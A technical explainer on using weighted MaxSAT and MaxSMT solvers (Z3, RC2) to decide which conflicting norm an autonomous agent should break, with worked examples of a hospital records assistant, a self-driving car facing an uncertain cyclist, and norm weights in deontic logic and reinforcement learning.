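# Weighted MaxSAT and MaxSMT for agents whose norms conflict

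## How a solver chooses which norm to break

Weighted maximum satisfiability (weighted MaxSAT) is an optimization problem from logic. The input is a set of formulas over true/false variables. Some formulas are mandatory, and each of the others has a numerical weight. A solver looks for values that make every mandatory formula true and minimize the total weight of the other formulas left false. MaxSMT extends the problem to formulas that can also include numbers, times and other typed data.

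Weighted MaxSAT and MaxSMT are both used in scheduling and planning, and both also suit a problem in designing autonomous agents. If a designer writes an agent's norms, meaning its obligations and prohibitions, as logical formulas, the agent will sooner or later meet a situation in which it cannot keep all of them. In weighted MaxSAT, each norm has a weight, and the solver returns a plan for which the broken norms have the lowest total weight. Computer scientists understand this computation well, but there is much less agreement about where the weights should come from. People have tried quite different sources, including a designer's judgement, a language model's reading of a user's wishes, a schedule of fines, and observed behaviour.

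### A conflict that plain logic cannot settle

In an invented example, it is 17:00 and a hospital's software assistant has to send a patient's record to another clinic. Three norms apply: redact the record, send it by 18:00, and get the doctor's sign-off. Redaction would delay sending to 19:00 or later. The doctor signs the record as it is sent, and can do so only until 18:00. So if the assistant redacts the record, it must break the other two norms.

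A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a formula built from true/false variables and either finds values that make it true or reports that none exist. The formula is normally a list of clauses that must all hold, where each clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver does the same for formulas that may also contain statements such as t ≥ 19, where t is an integer. Given the facts of the case and all three norms, either kind of solver reports "unsatisfiable". This answer is correct, but it doesn't help the assistant, which still has to act at 17:00. Many solvers can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that cannot all hold together, such as {redact, send by 18:00} here, but a core doesn't determine which norm to break.

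MaxSAT splits the constraints into two kinds. Every returned plan must satisfy the hard constraints, but the solver may leave a soft constraint unsatisfied for a stated penalty. *Revisiting SAT-Based Solvers* (Alòs, Ansótegui and Torres, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which a weighted clause is a pair (c, w), the weight w is a natural number or infinity, and the clause is hard when w is infinite. The weighted partial MaxSAT problem is to satisfy all the hard clauses while minimizing the total weight of the falsified soft ones. ("Partial" means that some clauses are hard.) For MaxSMT, *νZ* (Bjørner and Phan) starts from a hard formula F₀ and weighted soft formulas F₁ to Fₙ. The task is to pick the subset of soft formulas that is jointly satisfiable with F₀ and has the greatest total weight. Maximizing the weight kept is equivalent to minimizing the weight lost, since the two add up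 to a fixed total.

For norms it helps to name the losses. Let φₙ be the formula for norm n, w(n) its weight, and zₙ a violation variable, which is true exactly when the plan breaks n. Counting true as 1 and false as 0, the solver's problem is

$$\min \sum_{n} w(n)\, z_n \quad \text{subject to the hard constraints and } z_n \leftrightarrow \neg\varphi_n .$$

Programmers often write only half of that equivalence, "φₙ or zₙ", which forces zₙ to be true when the norm is broken and leaves it free otherwise. An optimal solution still sets zₙ to false when the norm is kept, because setting it to true would add an unnecessary penalty. If the search is stopped early, however, the violation variables can mark norms as broken that the plan actually keeps. Alòs and colleagues note that modern solvers typically use the one-directional version, but they kept both directions in their own solver because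 it seemed to run better.

A norm with a condition, such as "if the record contains a diagnosis, redact it", is encoded as "condition implies duty", so a plan satisfies it whenever the condition is false. If the condition is a fact about the world, the designer has to fix that fact with a hard constraint. Otherwise the solver can set "the record contains a diagnosis" to false, and it will do so whenever that lowers the total weight of the norms the plan breaks.

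### The patient's record in Z3

Z3 is an SMT solver from Microsoft Research, and Bjørner and Phan named its optimizing extension νZ. In Python, programmers use the extension through the `Optimize` object, with `add` for hard constraints and `add_soft` for soft ones. The Mintlify-hosted tutorial follows the same pattern. Let t be the hour at which the record goes out, r mean "redacted" and s mean "signed off". The scenario and its weights of 5, 4 and 3 are invented.

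```python
from z3 import *

t = Int('t')
r, s = Bools('r s')

opt = Optimize()
opt.add(t >= 17)                 # it is already 17:00
opt.add(Implies(r, t >= 19))     # redaction delays sending
opt.add(Implies(s, t <= 18))     # sign-off only until 18:00

opt.add_soft(r, weight=5)        # redact
opt.add_soft(t <= 18, weight=4)  # send by 18:00
opt.add_soft(s, weight=3)        # get sign-off

if opt.check() == sat:
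    m = opt.model()
    print(m[t], m[r], m[s])
```

The optimal plan sets r to false and s to true, so the agent sends the record now, signed and unredacted. The soft constraints this plan violates have a total weight of 5. The solver can return either 17 or 18 for t, because both hours satisfy every constraint the plan keeps and the encoding has no constraint that favors the earlier one. A designer who cares which hour is chosen has to add one.

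With the exact hour left aside, the hard constraints allow four kinds of plan.

| Plan | Norms broken | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Send by 18:00, signed, unredacted | redact | 5 |
| Redact, send at 19:00 or later, unsigned | send by 18:00, sign-off | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Send by 18:00, unsigned, unredacted | redact, sign-off | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Send at 19:00 or later, unsigned, unredacted | all three | 12 |

The solver breaks the redaction norm, even though it is the heaviest, because the two lighter norms must be kept or broken together and their combined weight is greater.

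The table also shows how the hard constraints narrow the choice before the weights are compared. A plan's violation set is the set of norms it breaks, and it is minimal when no feasible plan breaks only a proper subset of those norms. Two of the four sets are minimal, {redact} and {send by 18:00, sign-off}. The plans in the last two rows each break every norm that some other feasible plan breaks, plus at least one more. As long as all the weights are positive, such a plan can never have the lowest total weight of broken norms, so the weights decide only between the first two rows.

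Z3's optimizer also accepts text input in an extension of SMT-LIB, the common input language of SMT solvers. Bjørner and Phan write the command for a soft constraint as `assert-soft`, followed by a formula and an optional weight. According to Microsoft's *Arithmetical Optimization*, a page of the official Z3 guide, the default weight is 1, so breaking any norm entered without a weight carries the same penalty. An optional identifier puts soft constraints into separate groups, which Z3 by default optimizes in the order they are declared, as Microsoft's *Combining Objectives* explains.

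### Searching by cores

Anyone can draw up the table by hand for four kinds of plan, but forty independent yes/no choices give about a trillion combinations. A solver therefore needs a way to prove that a plan has the lowest total weight of broken norms without listing every other plan. One widely used family of methods, core-guided search, starts by assuming that no norm has to be broken. It then relaxes that assumption in small steps, each of which raises the proven minimum for the total weight.

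The solver first passes the hard constraints to an ordinary SAT or SMT solver and adds the soft constraints as assumptions, which are formulas to treat as true for this call. If the call succeeds, no soft constraint has to be broken. If it fails, the call returns a core, which is a set of assumptions that cannot all be true under the hard constraints. Every feasible plan breaks at least one member of the core, so the total weight of the soft constraints it breaks is at least the smallest weight in the core. The solver adds that smallest weight to a running lower bound.

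On the patient's record, the first call might return the core {r, t ≤ 18}. The weights are 5 and 4, so the lower bound rises from 0 to 4. To avoid counting that 4 twice, the solver splits r into two copies, one of weight 4 and one of weight 1. It then replaces the weight-4 copy and t ≤ 18 with one new soft constraint, "r or t ≤ 18", of weight 4. The bound already includes the 4 for breaking one of the pair, and the new constraint adds another 4 only for plans that break both.

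The second call also fails. The leftover copy of r (weight 1) conflicts with s (weight 3), so {r, s} is a core and the bound rises by 1, to 5. The solver splits s into copies of weight 1 and 2, then replaces the two weight-1 copies, one of r and one of s, with "r or s", also of weight 1. The third call succeeds.

| Call | Soft constraints, with weights | Result | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r: 5; t ≤ 18: 4; s: 3 | core {r, t ≤ 18} | 4 |
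| 2 | r: 1; s: 3; (r or t ≤ 18): 4 | core {r, s} | 5 |
| 3 | s: 2; (r or t ≤ 18): 4; (r or s): 1 | satisfiable with t = 17, r false, s true | 5 |

The plan found in the third call breaks one original norm, redaction, for a penalty of 5. The lower bound is also 5, so no plan has a smaller penalty and the search ends. The rewriting also preserves every other plan's penalty. Redacting and sending at 19:00 breaks only one constraint in the last row, s at weight 2, and adding this to the lower bound of 5 gives the 7 from the earlier table. Breaking all three norms adds 2 + 4 + 1 to the 5, for a total of 12.

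For larger cores, Bjørner and Phan describe the replacement rule of an algorithm called MaxRes, which they take from Nina Narodytska and Fahiem Bacchus. After the splitting, the core consists of k constraints F₁ to F_k of equal weight. The solver removes them and adds k − 1 new ones:

$$F'_i = F_{i+1} \lor (F_1 \land \dots \land F_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, k-1 .$$

Any feasible plan breaks exactly one fewer of the new constraints than of the old ones, and the increase in the lower bound accounts for the difference. To see why, let F_m be the first of F₁, F₂ and so on that the plan breaks. For every i below m, the conjunction of F₁ to F_i is true, so F′ᵢ is true. From i = m onwards the conjunction is false, so F′ᵢ is broken exactly when F_{i+1} is. Each broken old constraint after F_m therefore matches one broken new constraint, and only F_m has no match. With k = 2 the rule gives the single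 "or" of the worked example.

A solver may find the cores in a different order, or find larger ones. If {r, s} had come first, the bound would have gone to 3 and then to 5. If the first call had returned all three norms as one core, the bound would have gone to 3, then 4, then 5, which takes one more round. The optimum is the same each time, but the effort can differ. Alòs and colleagues prove that, for some problems, one sequence of cores leads to formulas that are exponentially harder for a SAT solver's kind of reasoning than the formulas produced by another sequence.

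Their example has twelve soft constraints of weight 1, one for making each entry true in a grid of four rows and three columns. Hard constraints allow at most one true entry in any row and in any column. At most three entries can be true, so the optimum, the smallest total weight of violated soft constraints, is 9. If the solver takes its cores from the columns, it finds that each column of four must have three false entries. That makes 9, and the remaining formula is trivially satisfiable. If it takes its cores from the rows, it finds that each row of three must have two false entries, which makes only 8. It must then refute the claim that four rows can each have a true entry in a different one of three columns. This is the pigeonhole principle with four pigeons and three holes, a well-known hard case for SAT solvers, and larger versions of the grid take exponentially long.

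The same paper also found this effect in practice by running solvers on benchmark problems with the soft clauses in four orders, the original and three random shuffles. EvalMaxSAT, a leading core-guided solver, solved 10 problems in one order but failed to solve them within an hour in another. The same happened with the paper's own solver on 35 problems. So the order in which a programmer lists an agent's norms can affect how long the agent waits for its plan, even though it doesn't change the minimum total weight of the norms the agent must break.

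The search can also approach the optimum from above. Z3's older method, WMax, finds a feasible plan, forbids every plan with an equal or higher penalty, and repeats until no plan is left. On the patient's record, it might find plans with penalties of 12, 7 and then 5, and then fail to find a lower one, which proves that 5 is optimal. Each intermediate result is a usable plan, which helps an agent with a deadline of its own. Bjørner and Phan report that the method works remarkably well in many cases but does very badly on most of the large benchmarks used by MaxSAT researchers.

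### Plans with several steps

In the patient's record, a single number, t, represents the whole timetable. But most plans are sequences of actions, and a SAT-based solver has no built-in way to represent their order. The usual solution is to fix the number of steps in advance and create a copy of each action and state variable for every step.

With one-hour steps, the assistant would have variables such as redact₁₇, redact₁₈ and send₁₇ for actions, and redacted₁₈ and sent₁₉ for states. Hard constraints link the variables for different hours. The record counts as sent at a given hour exactly when it was already sent or the assistant sent it in the hour before, and it counts as redacted from two hours after redaction starts. Other hard constraints fix the initial state and the goal. The solver then assigns values to all the variables at once, and the plan is the list of action variables it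 set to true.

*Exploiting MaxSAT for Preference-Based Planning*, by Juma, Hsu and McIlraith, describes MSPlan, a planner built on this idea. Its main variables represent changes of state. For example, one variable is true when a truck goes from location 1 to location 2 at step 4. Hard clauses require each change to start from the value that the previous step ended with, and they rule out pairs of actions that interfere. They also require every action to occur with all the changes it causes, and every change to occur with an action that causes it, except for a special class of changes that includes a value staying the same. Each preference becomes a single soft clause, which is satisfied if some change in the last step produces the desired value. The weights come from the problem's metric, which might assign a penalty of 10 to a missed delivery time and 5 to a missed location.

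MSPlan deals only with preferences about the final state, whereas norms often concern the way there. "Never send an unredacted record" is a claim about every step. To encode it, a designer can add one hard constraint for each step i:

$$\text{send}_i \rightarrow (\text{redacted}_i \lor z) .$$

All of these share a single violation variable z, so the plan is penalized once, however often it breaks the norm. After the first unredacted record, each further one adds no penalty. Using a separate variable zᵢ for each step instead penalizes every occurrence. Neither version is neutral, and the choice between them can matter as much as the weight itself.

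Fixing the number of steps also limits the guarantee of optimality. Juma and colleagues prove that their plan is the best among all plans of the chosen length, but a longer plan may be better. If the solver tries every length up to some k, the best plan found is optimal only among plans of up to k steps. In the hospital, a timetable that ends at 18:00 contains no plan with redaction, so the solver would return "send it unredacted" as optimal because of the timetable's length rather than the weights. Longer timetables take more computing time, because every added step adds another copy of all the variables. When Juma and colleagues tested MSPlan, it spent a good part of its running time building up the lengths one after another. Planners based on heuristic search solved more problems and were generally faster, with plans of comparable quality.

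### Solvers in current use

According to Microsoft's *Advanced Topics*, part of the official Z3 guide, MaxRes is now Z3's default algorithm for MaxSAT. The developers chose it based on benchmarks from the MaxSAT competition, and users can switch to other algorithms, such as WMax. Older tutorials still online name different defaults, so the official guide is more reliable on this point.

Z3 is convenient when norms mention hours or amounts of money, but a dedicated MaxSAT solver is enough when every norm can be expressed with true-or-false variables. *RC2*, by Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva, describes a popular core-guided solver written in Python and included in the PySAT toolkit. RC2 is short for "relaxable cardinality constraints". After finding a core, the solver adds a constraint that allows at most one of its members to be broken, and raises the limit to two, three and so on only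 if later calls require it. According to PySAT's documentation, RC2 ranked first among exact solvers in both the weighted and unweighted categories at the 2018 and 2019 MaxSAT Evaluations. A second version, made for weighted problems, starts with the heaviest soft clauses and adds lighter ones level by level.

RC2 has no integers, so the patient's record needs a third true/false variable, "out by 18:00", in place of t. PySAT numbers its variables and writes negation as a minus sign. Here 1 is "redacted", 2 is "signed off" and 3 is "out by 18:00":

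```python
from pysat.formula import WCNF
from pysat.examples.rc2 import RC2

w = WCNF()
w.append([-1, -3])        # redacted implies not out by 18:00
w.append([-2, 3])         # signed off implies out by 18:00
w.append([1], weight=5)
w.append([3], weight=4)
w.append([2], weight=3)

with RC2(w) as rc2:
    print(rc2.compute(), rc2.cost)   # [-1, 2, 3] 5
```

RC2 gives the same answer as Z3. It can also list further solutions from best to worst, which here have costs 5, 7, 8 and 12. One setting limits the list to solutions with different minimal correction subsets, which this report calls minimal violation sets. The list is useful to a person who has to approve the agent's choice. The assistant could present "unredacted, at 5" next to "late and unsigned, at 7" to show how close the two options are in cost.

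Newer solvers slightly outperform RC2. Alòs and colleagues compared solvers on the 553 unweighted problems of the 2024 MaxSAT Evaluation, with an hour and 32 GB of memory for each problem. The better of RC2's two configurations solved 399, and EvalMaxSAT solved 418. Their own solver, which uses a machine-learning model to pick a configuration for each problem, solved 425. These problems have no varying weights, so the ranking is only a rough guide for conflicts between norms. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2026) still uses RC2 for its experiments. The choice of solver makes no practical difference for a problem as small as the patient's record, but it begins to matter when many steps multiply the variables.

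### What an optimality guarantee covers

When a solver such as Z3 or RC2 finishes and reports a cost of 5, it has found a plan with that cost that satisfies the hard constraints and proved that no plan with a lower cost does. Alòs and colleagues show how to combine the proofs behind each core and the replacement steps between them into a certificate of this result that a separate program could check. If the hard constraints contradict each other, the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and no plan, so a designer who makes every important norm hard will get no plan when those norms conflict.

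All of this concerns the formulas the solver received. Orvalho and colleagues, who have language models write the encodings, say that the answer is optimal only for the problem as the language model encoded it. To check whether the answer was also right, they had to compare it with a reference encoding prepared separately for each test problem. They do not assume that anyone would have such a reference in real use.

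In the patient's record example, one mistaken hard constraint can make the solver break the wrong norm. The third hard constraint, "signed off implies out by 18:00", assumes that the doctor signs the file as it leaves. Suppose the doctor can instead approve at 17:30 a release that happens at 19:00. Without that constraint, and with all three weights unchanged, the optimal plan is to redact the record, get the approval and send it late, violating norms with a total weight of 4. The assistant that sent the record unredacted would then have done the wrong thing because of a mistaken belief about office procedure, even though its proof of optimality was valid.

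Options that nobody encoded are harder to notice. The assistant might have called the other clinic to ask whether 19:00 would do, or sent the two urgent pages and left the rest for the morning. Neither option has a variable, so no plan can include it, and the solver's output doesn't show that it is missing.

The proof takes the weights as premises, just as it does the hard constraints. If a patient's privacy has weight 5, punctuality 4 and a signature 3, the solver can show that breaking the privacy norm violates less total weight than breaking the other two, because 5 is less than 7. The person who entered the weights is responsible for justifying them and the choice of norms.

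## Weights set by the designer: a car, an emergency vehicle and a cyclist

The most direct way to get weights is to have the designer who writes the norms set them. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) assume that the designer gives each norm a positive whole number as its weight, and they show when an agent can use a MaxSAT solver to find its best decision. ("Deontic" means "about duties" and "doxastic" means "about beliefs".) Beliefs matter because many norms have conditions, and an agent often has to act before it knows whether a condition holds.

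In the example, an autonomous car has detected an emergency vehicle approaching from behind but has no information about whether there is a cyclist on its right. The norm "move right if an emergency vehicle approaches" has weight 1, and "do not move right if a cyclist is there" has weight 2.

### Conditional norms and dilemmas

Let r stand for "the car moves right", e for "an emergency vehicle is approaching" and c for "a cyclist is on the right". Engesser and Ciabattoni write the first norm as O(r|e), "r is obligatory given e", and the second as F(r|c), "r is forbidden given c". When a norm's condition holds, an unconditional norm follows, which logicians call factual detachment. For example, O(r|e) and e give Or, "r is obligatory". The language also allows norms about norms, such as an obligation to forbid smoking wherever drinking is forbidden.

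Engesser and Ciabattoni treat O(r|e) as a variable of its own, which is true if the norm exists, whether or not an emergency vehicle is approaching. They do not read it as the simpler implication "if e, then Or", because an implication with a false condition is true. On a road with no emergency vehicle, "if an emergency vehicle approaches, speed up" would then count as an existing obligation, and so would every other duty attached to the same condition.

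If there is both an emergency vehicle and a cyclist, detachment gives Or (moving right is obligatory) and Fr (moving right is forbidden). Standard deontic logic has an axiom that rules out this combination, so a description of the car's situation would be contradictory, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

Engesser and Ciabattoni start instead from Brian Chellas's Minimal Deontic Logic, in which each possible world has a list of obligatory propositions. Each proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. The list can't contain the empty set, so nothing impossible is obligatory. But two propositions can be on the list without their conjunction being on it. "Move right" and "do not move right" can therefore both be obligatory, even though their conjunction can't be.

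They then restrict the logic to obligations and prohibitions about single atoms, such as r, and prove that reasoning in this fragment is the same as ordinary propositional reasoning, with Or (r is obligatory) and Fr (r is forbidden) as separate variables. Both can therefore be true without contradiction. The conflict appears only when the car acts, because r itself must be either true or false.

The restriction prevents a designer from writing "pull over or stop" as the content of an obligation, but it also blocks Alf Ross's paradox, in which the obligation to mail a letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it. A designer who needs a duty with alternatives could add a decision variable for "pull over or stop" and define it with a hard constraint.

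### One breach, charged once or twice

For each norm n, Engesser and Ciabattoni define a violation condition χₙ, a formula that is true exactly when the agent breaks the norm.

| Kind of norm | Violation condition |
|---|---|
| Conditional obligation to do r, given e | the norm exists, e is true and r is false |
| Conditional prohibition of r, given c | the norm exists, c is true and r is true |
| Unconditional obligation Or | Or is true and r is false |
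| Unconditional prohibition Fr | Fr is true and r is true |

For a conditional norm that exists, this matches the "condition implies duty" encoding of the previous section.

The designer also chooses which norms carry a weight, and the definition allows both O(r|e) and Or on the list. Listing both can distort the result. When an emergency vehicle approaches, O(r|e) triggers Or, so a car that stays where it is violates both norms and incurs both weights for a single failure to move. If the designer adds Or to the example with a weight of 1, the penalty for staying rises from 1 to 2, which equals the weight of the cyclist norm. If Or has a weight of 2, the penalty is 3. Engesser and Ciabattoni avoid this by listing only the conditional norms in their example, and a designer should probably do the same unless the failure is meant to count twice.

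### A car that does not know about the cyclist

The car has two possible decisions, and their costs depend on a fact that it doesn't know.

| Decision | Cost with a cyclist | Cost without a cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Engesser and Ciabattoni define two ways to cost a decision. The objective cost is the total weight of the norms that the decision breaks in the actual situation. If there is no cyclist, moving right has the lower objective cost, and if there is one, staying does. The subjective cost depends only on what the car believes. It is the highest cost that the decision could have in any situation compatible with those beliefs:

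$$\text{cost}_{\text{sub}}(d) = \max_{s \in S(d)} \; \sum_{n \text{ broken in } s} w(n)$$

Here d is a decision and S(d) is the set of situations that the car's beliefs leave open if it makes that decision. The best subjective decision is the one with the lowest worst-case cost. For the car, that is staying put, which has a cost of 1 whether or not there is a cyclist. If the road is clear, the car blocks the emergency vehicle unnecessarily.

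Engesser and Ciabattoni explain in a footnote that they use the worst case because they consider the best case unrealistic and an average unjustified, as the situations need not be equally likely. But this is a reason to reject an unweighted average, and a car may have some estimate of how likely a cyclist is.

In a calculation that is not in the paper, let p be the probability that a cyclist is there. Moving right has an expected cost of 2p and staying has a cost of 1, so moving right has the lower expected cost whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.01, its expected cost is 0.02, one fiftieth of the cost of staying. The worst-case rule still keeps the car in place, because it treats every cyclist that the car can't rule out as certainly there.

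The rule therefore matters as much as the weights, and it changes their effect. If the emergency norm has weight a and the cyclist norm has weight b, the expected-cost rule moves the car to the right when p, the chance of a cyclist, is below a/b. A designer who wants the car to move only if that chance is under 1% can set a to 1 and b to 100. Under the worst-case rule, these weights lead to the same behavior as 1 and 2, because the rule depends only on which weight is larger.

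*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) instead defines an agent's obligation as the action with the highest expected value. It averages over all the worlds the agent considers possible, giving each the same probability, and leaves unequal probabilities for future work. If the car's two situations are equally probable, moving right has an average penalty of (2 + 0)/2 = 1, the same as staying. If the designer divides "no cyclist" into "empty lane" and "parked bicycle", the average penalty for moving right over the three situations is only 2/3, which breaks the tie. Nothing on the road has changed, so Engesser and Ciabattoni's objection to plain averages seems right.

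One of Cignarale's examples, the Miners' Puzzle, shows how the two rules can disagree. Ten miners are all in one of two shafts, a flood is coming, and the rescuers don't know which shaft they are in. The rescuers can block one shaft, which saves all ten miners if it is the right one and kills all ten if it isn't. If they block neither, one miner dies. At even odds, blocking a shaft leads to five deaths on average and ten in the worst case, so both rules favor blocking neither. If the rescuers are instead 95% sure that the miners are in shaft A, blocking A leads to half a death on average. Minimizing expected deaths therefore favors blocking A, as it does at any probability above 90%. The worst case is still ten deaths, so the worst-case rule still favors blocking neither.

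Excessive caution can also come from a strict ranking of norms. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes a self-driving car whose highest priority is to avoid collisions. If no other goal can outweigh that priority, the car stays in the garage, because every trip carries a small risk of collision.

### Norms about beliefs

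Engesser and Ciabattoni remove the gap between subjective and objective cost by rewriting the norms. In their logic, the car believes a statement if it is true in every situation consistent with the car's information. B(c) means "the car believes that there is a cyclist", and Poss(c) means "the car can't rule out a cyclist". If the car has no information about whether there is a cyclist, B(c) is false and Poss(c) is true, so a prohibition with condition B(c) would not apply to the car, but one with condition Poss(c) would.

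The rewritten norms are:

- O(r | B(e) and not Poss(c)): move right if you believe that an emergency vehicle is coming and you can rule out a cyclist.
- F(r | Poss(c)): do not move right if you can't rule out a cyclist.

The two conditions can't both hold, so the norms never conflict. In the example, only the prohibition applies. Staying breaks no norm and moving right breaks one, so staying is the best decision whatever positive weights the norms have. Engesser and Ciabattoni give both norms a weight of 1 and point out that neither needs priority over the other.

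The designer still decides whether the cyclist or the emergency vehicle comes first, but now does so in the formulas instead of the weights, by adding the condition "not Poss(c)" to the emergency norm. The designer could instead have written O(r | B(e) and not B(c)) and F(r | B(c)), which never conflict either but make an uncertain car move right. Moving the decision into the formulas may be an improvement, since a colleague can read and dispute a condition more easily than a ratio of 2 to 1.

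Belief in this logic is all or nothing, but a car's perception software usually produces probabilities, so someone also has to choose the probability below which the car counts as having ruled out a cyclist. If that threshold is 0.5, the rewritten norms lead to the same behavior as the expected-cost rule with weights of 1 and 2.

The rewriting also changes what objective cost means. Suppose the car wrongly believes that the lane is clear, moves right and hits a cyclist. Poss(c) is false, so the prohibition doesn't apply, and the car has met its obligation to move. Its objective cost is 0 despite the collision, because the cost now depends on whether the car acted properly on its beliefs.

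### From the norms to MaxSAT clauses

The translation into weighted partial MaxSAT uses one true/false variable for each thing that the agent can decide, here only r. Hard clauses express any limits on which decisions are possible, and the example has none. For each norm, the translation then takes the violation condition χₙ and replaces everything in it that the agent can't change:

1. A decision variable stays as it is, and so does the agent's belief that it has made that decision.
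2. The agent's belief that it has not made a decision becomes the negation of the decision variable.
3. A fact outside the agent's control becomes "true" if the agent believes it and "false" if the agent believes its negation. This step also covers whether the norm exists.
4. Any other belief of the agent becomes "true" or "false", depending on whether the agent holds it.

The resulting formula contains only decision variables. The two-directional encoding from the previous section links it to the violation variable zₙ, and a soft clause "not zₙ" has the norm's weight. Engesser and Ciabattoni turn the hard constraints into clauses with the Tseitin transformation, a standard method that adds helper variables to keep the list of clauses short.

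The rewritten emergency norm is violated when the norm exists, B(e) is true, and both Poss(c) and r are false. Since the car can't rule out a cyclist, Poss(c) is true, so this condition is false. The rewritten prohibition is violated when the norm exists and both Poss(c) and r are true, which here reduces to r. Let z₁ be the violation variable of the emergency norm and z₂ that of the prohibition.

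| Clause | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| not z₁ | hard | no decision can break the emergency norm |
| not z₂, or r | hard | if z₂ is true, the car moves right |
| z₂, or not r | hard | if the car moves right, z₂ is true |
| not z₁ | soft, weight 1 | keep the emergency norm |
| not z₂ | soft, weight 1 | keep the prohibition |

The solver returns "stay" because an assignment with r false can satisfy all five clauses, at a cost of 0. If r is true, the third clause makes z₂ true, so the last clause fails and the cost is 1.

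Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the translation is correct under two conditions, and a third extends the result to objective cost.

- **Decision-sound:** at least one decision is possible, and every possible decision is consistent with the facts, the norms and the agent's beliefs.
- **Local:** the agent either controls whether each norm exists or has a definite belief about it, and the same is true of the norm's content. The condition of each conditional norm refers only to the agent's own beliefs.
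- **Truthful:** all the agent's beliefs about facts outside its control are correct.

If the problem is decision-sound and local, the best MaxSAT solutions correspond exactly to the decisions with the lowest subjective cost. If it is also truthful, they correspond exactly to those with the lowest objective cost. The proof relies on locality and on the logic's assumption that an agent always knows what it believes. Together these mean that a decision breaks the same norms in every situation compatible with the agent's beliefs. Each decision then has only one possible cost, so the worst-case maximum in the formula is redundant and the solver only has to minimize.

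The theorem also states that the translation takes polynomial time, so its running time grows moderately with the size of the problem. The solver may still need a long time to find the optimum. Decision-soundness is also a demanding condition. It depends on facts that the agent may not know, so the agent can't check it from its own beliefs and the designer has to guarantee it.

The original norms, with weights 1 and 2, are not local, because their conditions refer to the road rather than to the car's beliefs, so the theorem covers only the rewritten version. In the third step of the translation, the car has no belief about c, so there is no value to insert. If a programmer left c as a free variable, the solver would set it to false, as it would with an unfixed diagnosis in the patient's record, and return "move right" with a total weight of 0 for broken norms. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject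 this best-case assumption. To apply their worst-case rule, a program would have to find the decision that minimizes the total weight of broken norms when the unknown facts take the values that maximize it, and a single MaxSAT call only minimizes. In this small example, the programmer could get the right answer by fixing c as true, since the only norm that mentions c can be broken only when c is true.

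Engesser and Ciabattoni list problems that are not local as an immediate goal for further research. They had not yet implemented the translation or tested it on benchmarks, and as of early October 2026 no later version with an implementation appears to be available. The theorem shows that an existing solver can solve the translated problems, but nobody seems to have measured how well it performs with a realistic set of norms.

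### Duties that follow a violation

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only when the agent breaks another norm. For example, a car must not enter a cycle lane, but if it does, it must slow down. Engesser and Ciabattoni claim that any positive weights will handle this pair correctly, in the sense that breaking both norms always carries a higher total penalty than breaking only the first.

Let the first norm have weight a and the second weight b. The total weight of the violated norms is 0 for staying out of the lane, a for entering and slowing down, and a + b for entering at full speed. These totals put the three options in the right order for any positive a and b, so the claim holds for two norms on their own.

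A third norm can change the order. Suppose a barrier forces the car into the cycle lane while an emergency vehicle is behind it, and this norm, of weight k, forbids slowing down in front of emergency vehicles. Slowing down now violates norms with a total weight of a + k, and keeping speed violates norms with a total weight of a + b, so the car slows down only if b is greater than k. Engesser and Ciabattoni acknowledge this limit and say that the designer must choose suitable weights when several norms interact. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) shows that designers can instead rank obligations on separate levels in answer set programming, a form of logic programming.

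Engesser and Ciabattoni also suggest giving a specific norm a higher weight than a general one so that it takes precedence, but the same difficulty arises. This works for a single pair of norms. But if three general norms of weight 1 all required the car to move right, their combined weight of 3 would outweigh the specific norm about cyclists, which has weight 2 and requires the car to stay. The two lighter norms in the patient's record outweighed redaction in the same way.

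An agent's task can also interfere with its norms. For guidance on choosing weights, Engesser and Ciabattoni refer to *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan. The agent in that paper is a merchant in a simulated world who gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. The merchant learns by trial and error from numerical rewards and punishments (reinforcement learning). One norm forbids entering dangerous areas, where bandits attack. If the merchant is attacked, a contrary-to-duty obligation requires it to unload all its goods, so it loses the reward for selling them.

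For this pair, Neufeld and colleagues calculated the punishments with the smallest total that would make the merchant follow the norms. The results were 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for failing to unload. With these weights, the merchant unloaded its goods in the first dangerous area, which it had to cross, and avoided the second. A token punishment for keeping the goods would probably not have worked, because the merchant loses so much by unloading them. Engesser and Ciabattoni's claim compares only the weights of violations, so this doesn't refute it. But most agents have a task, and in MaxSAT the task would be one more soft constraint weighed against the norms.

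A second experiment in the same study shows the risk of assigning weights by importance. The merchant's more important norm was to reach the market before sunset, and its less important norm was to avoid dangerous areas. The norms conflicted because the only way to the market led through a dangerous area. The calculated punishments were 15.5 for breaking the more important norm and 57.5 for breaking the less important one. The likely reason is that the merchant already had an incentive to reach the market, where it could sell its goods, while a richer route through a second dangerous area gave it a reason to break the other norm. Giving the more important norm the larger punishment could have led to different behavior. Calculating the two punishments took about two and a half hours.

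## Equal weights: correcting financial violations in Taiwan

A designer who doesn't want to calculate weights can leave them all at 1, which is Z3's default. The solver then minimizes the number of broken soft constraints. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (Hsia, Yu and Jiang, 2026) uses equal weights for 87 penalty cases from Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission (FSC). A language model translates the statutes and the facts of each case into Z3 constraints, and Z3 looks for the smallest change that would make the case lawful.

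Hsia and colleagues treat the law as a hard constraint and the facts of the case as soft constraints, so some of the facts have to change. This reverses the arrangement in the examples of the patient's record and the car, where the norms were soft.

In the example of the patient's record, suppose the three norms are hard, and the soft constraints are "it is 17:00", "redaction takes two hours" and "the doctor can sign until 18:00". The solver can keep all three norms by changing the first fact to "it is 16:00". An assistant at 17:00 can't use this answer, but the hospital can learn from it that the work should have started an hour earlier. Making the facts soft therefore suits a compliance officer who wants to know what to put right, while an agent that has to act now is better off with soft norms.

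### From a penalty notice to Z3

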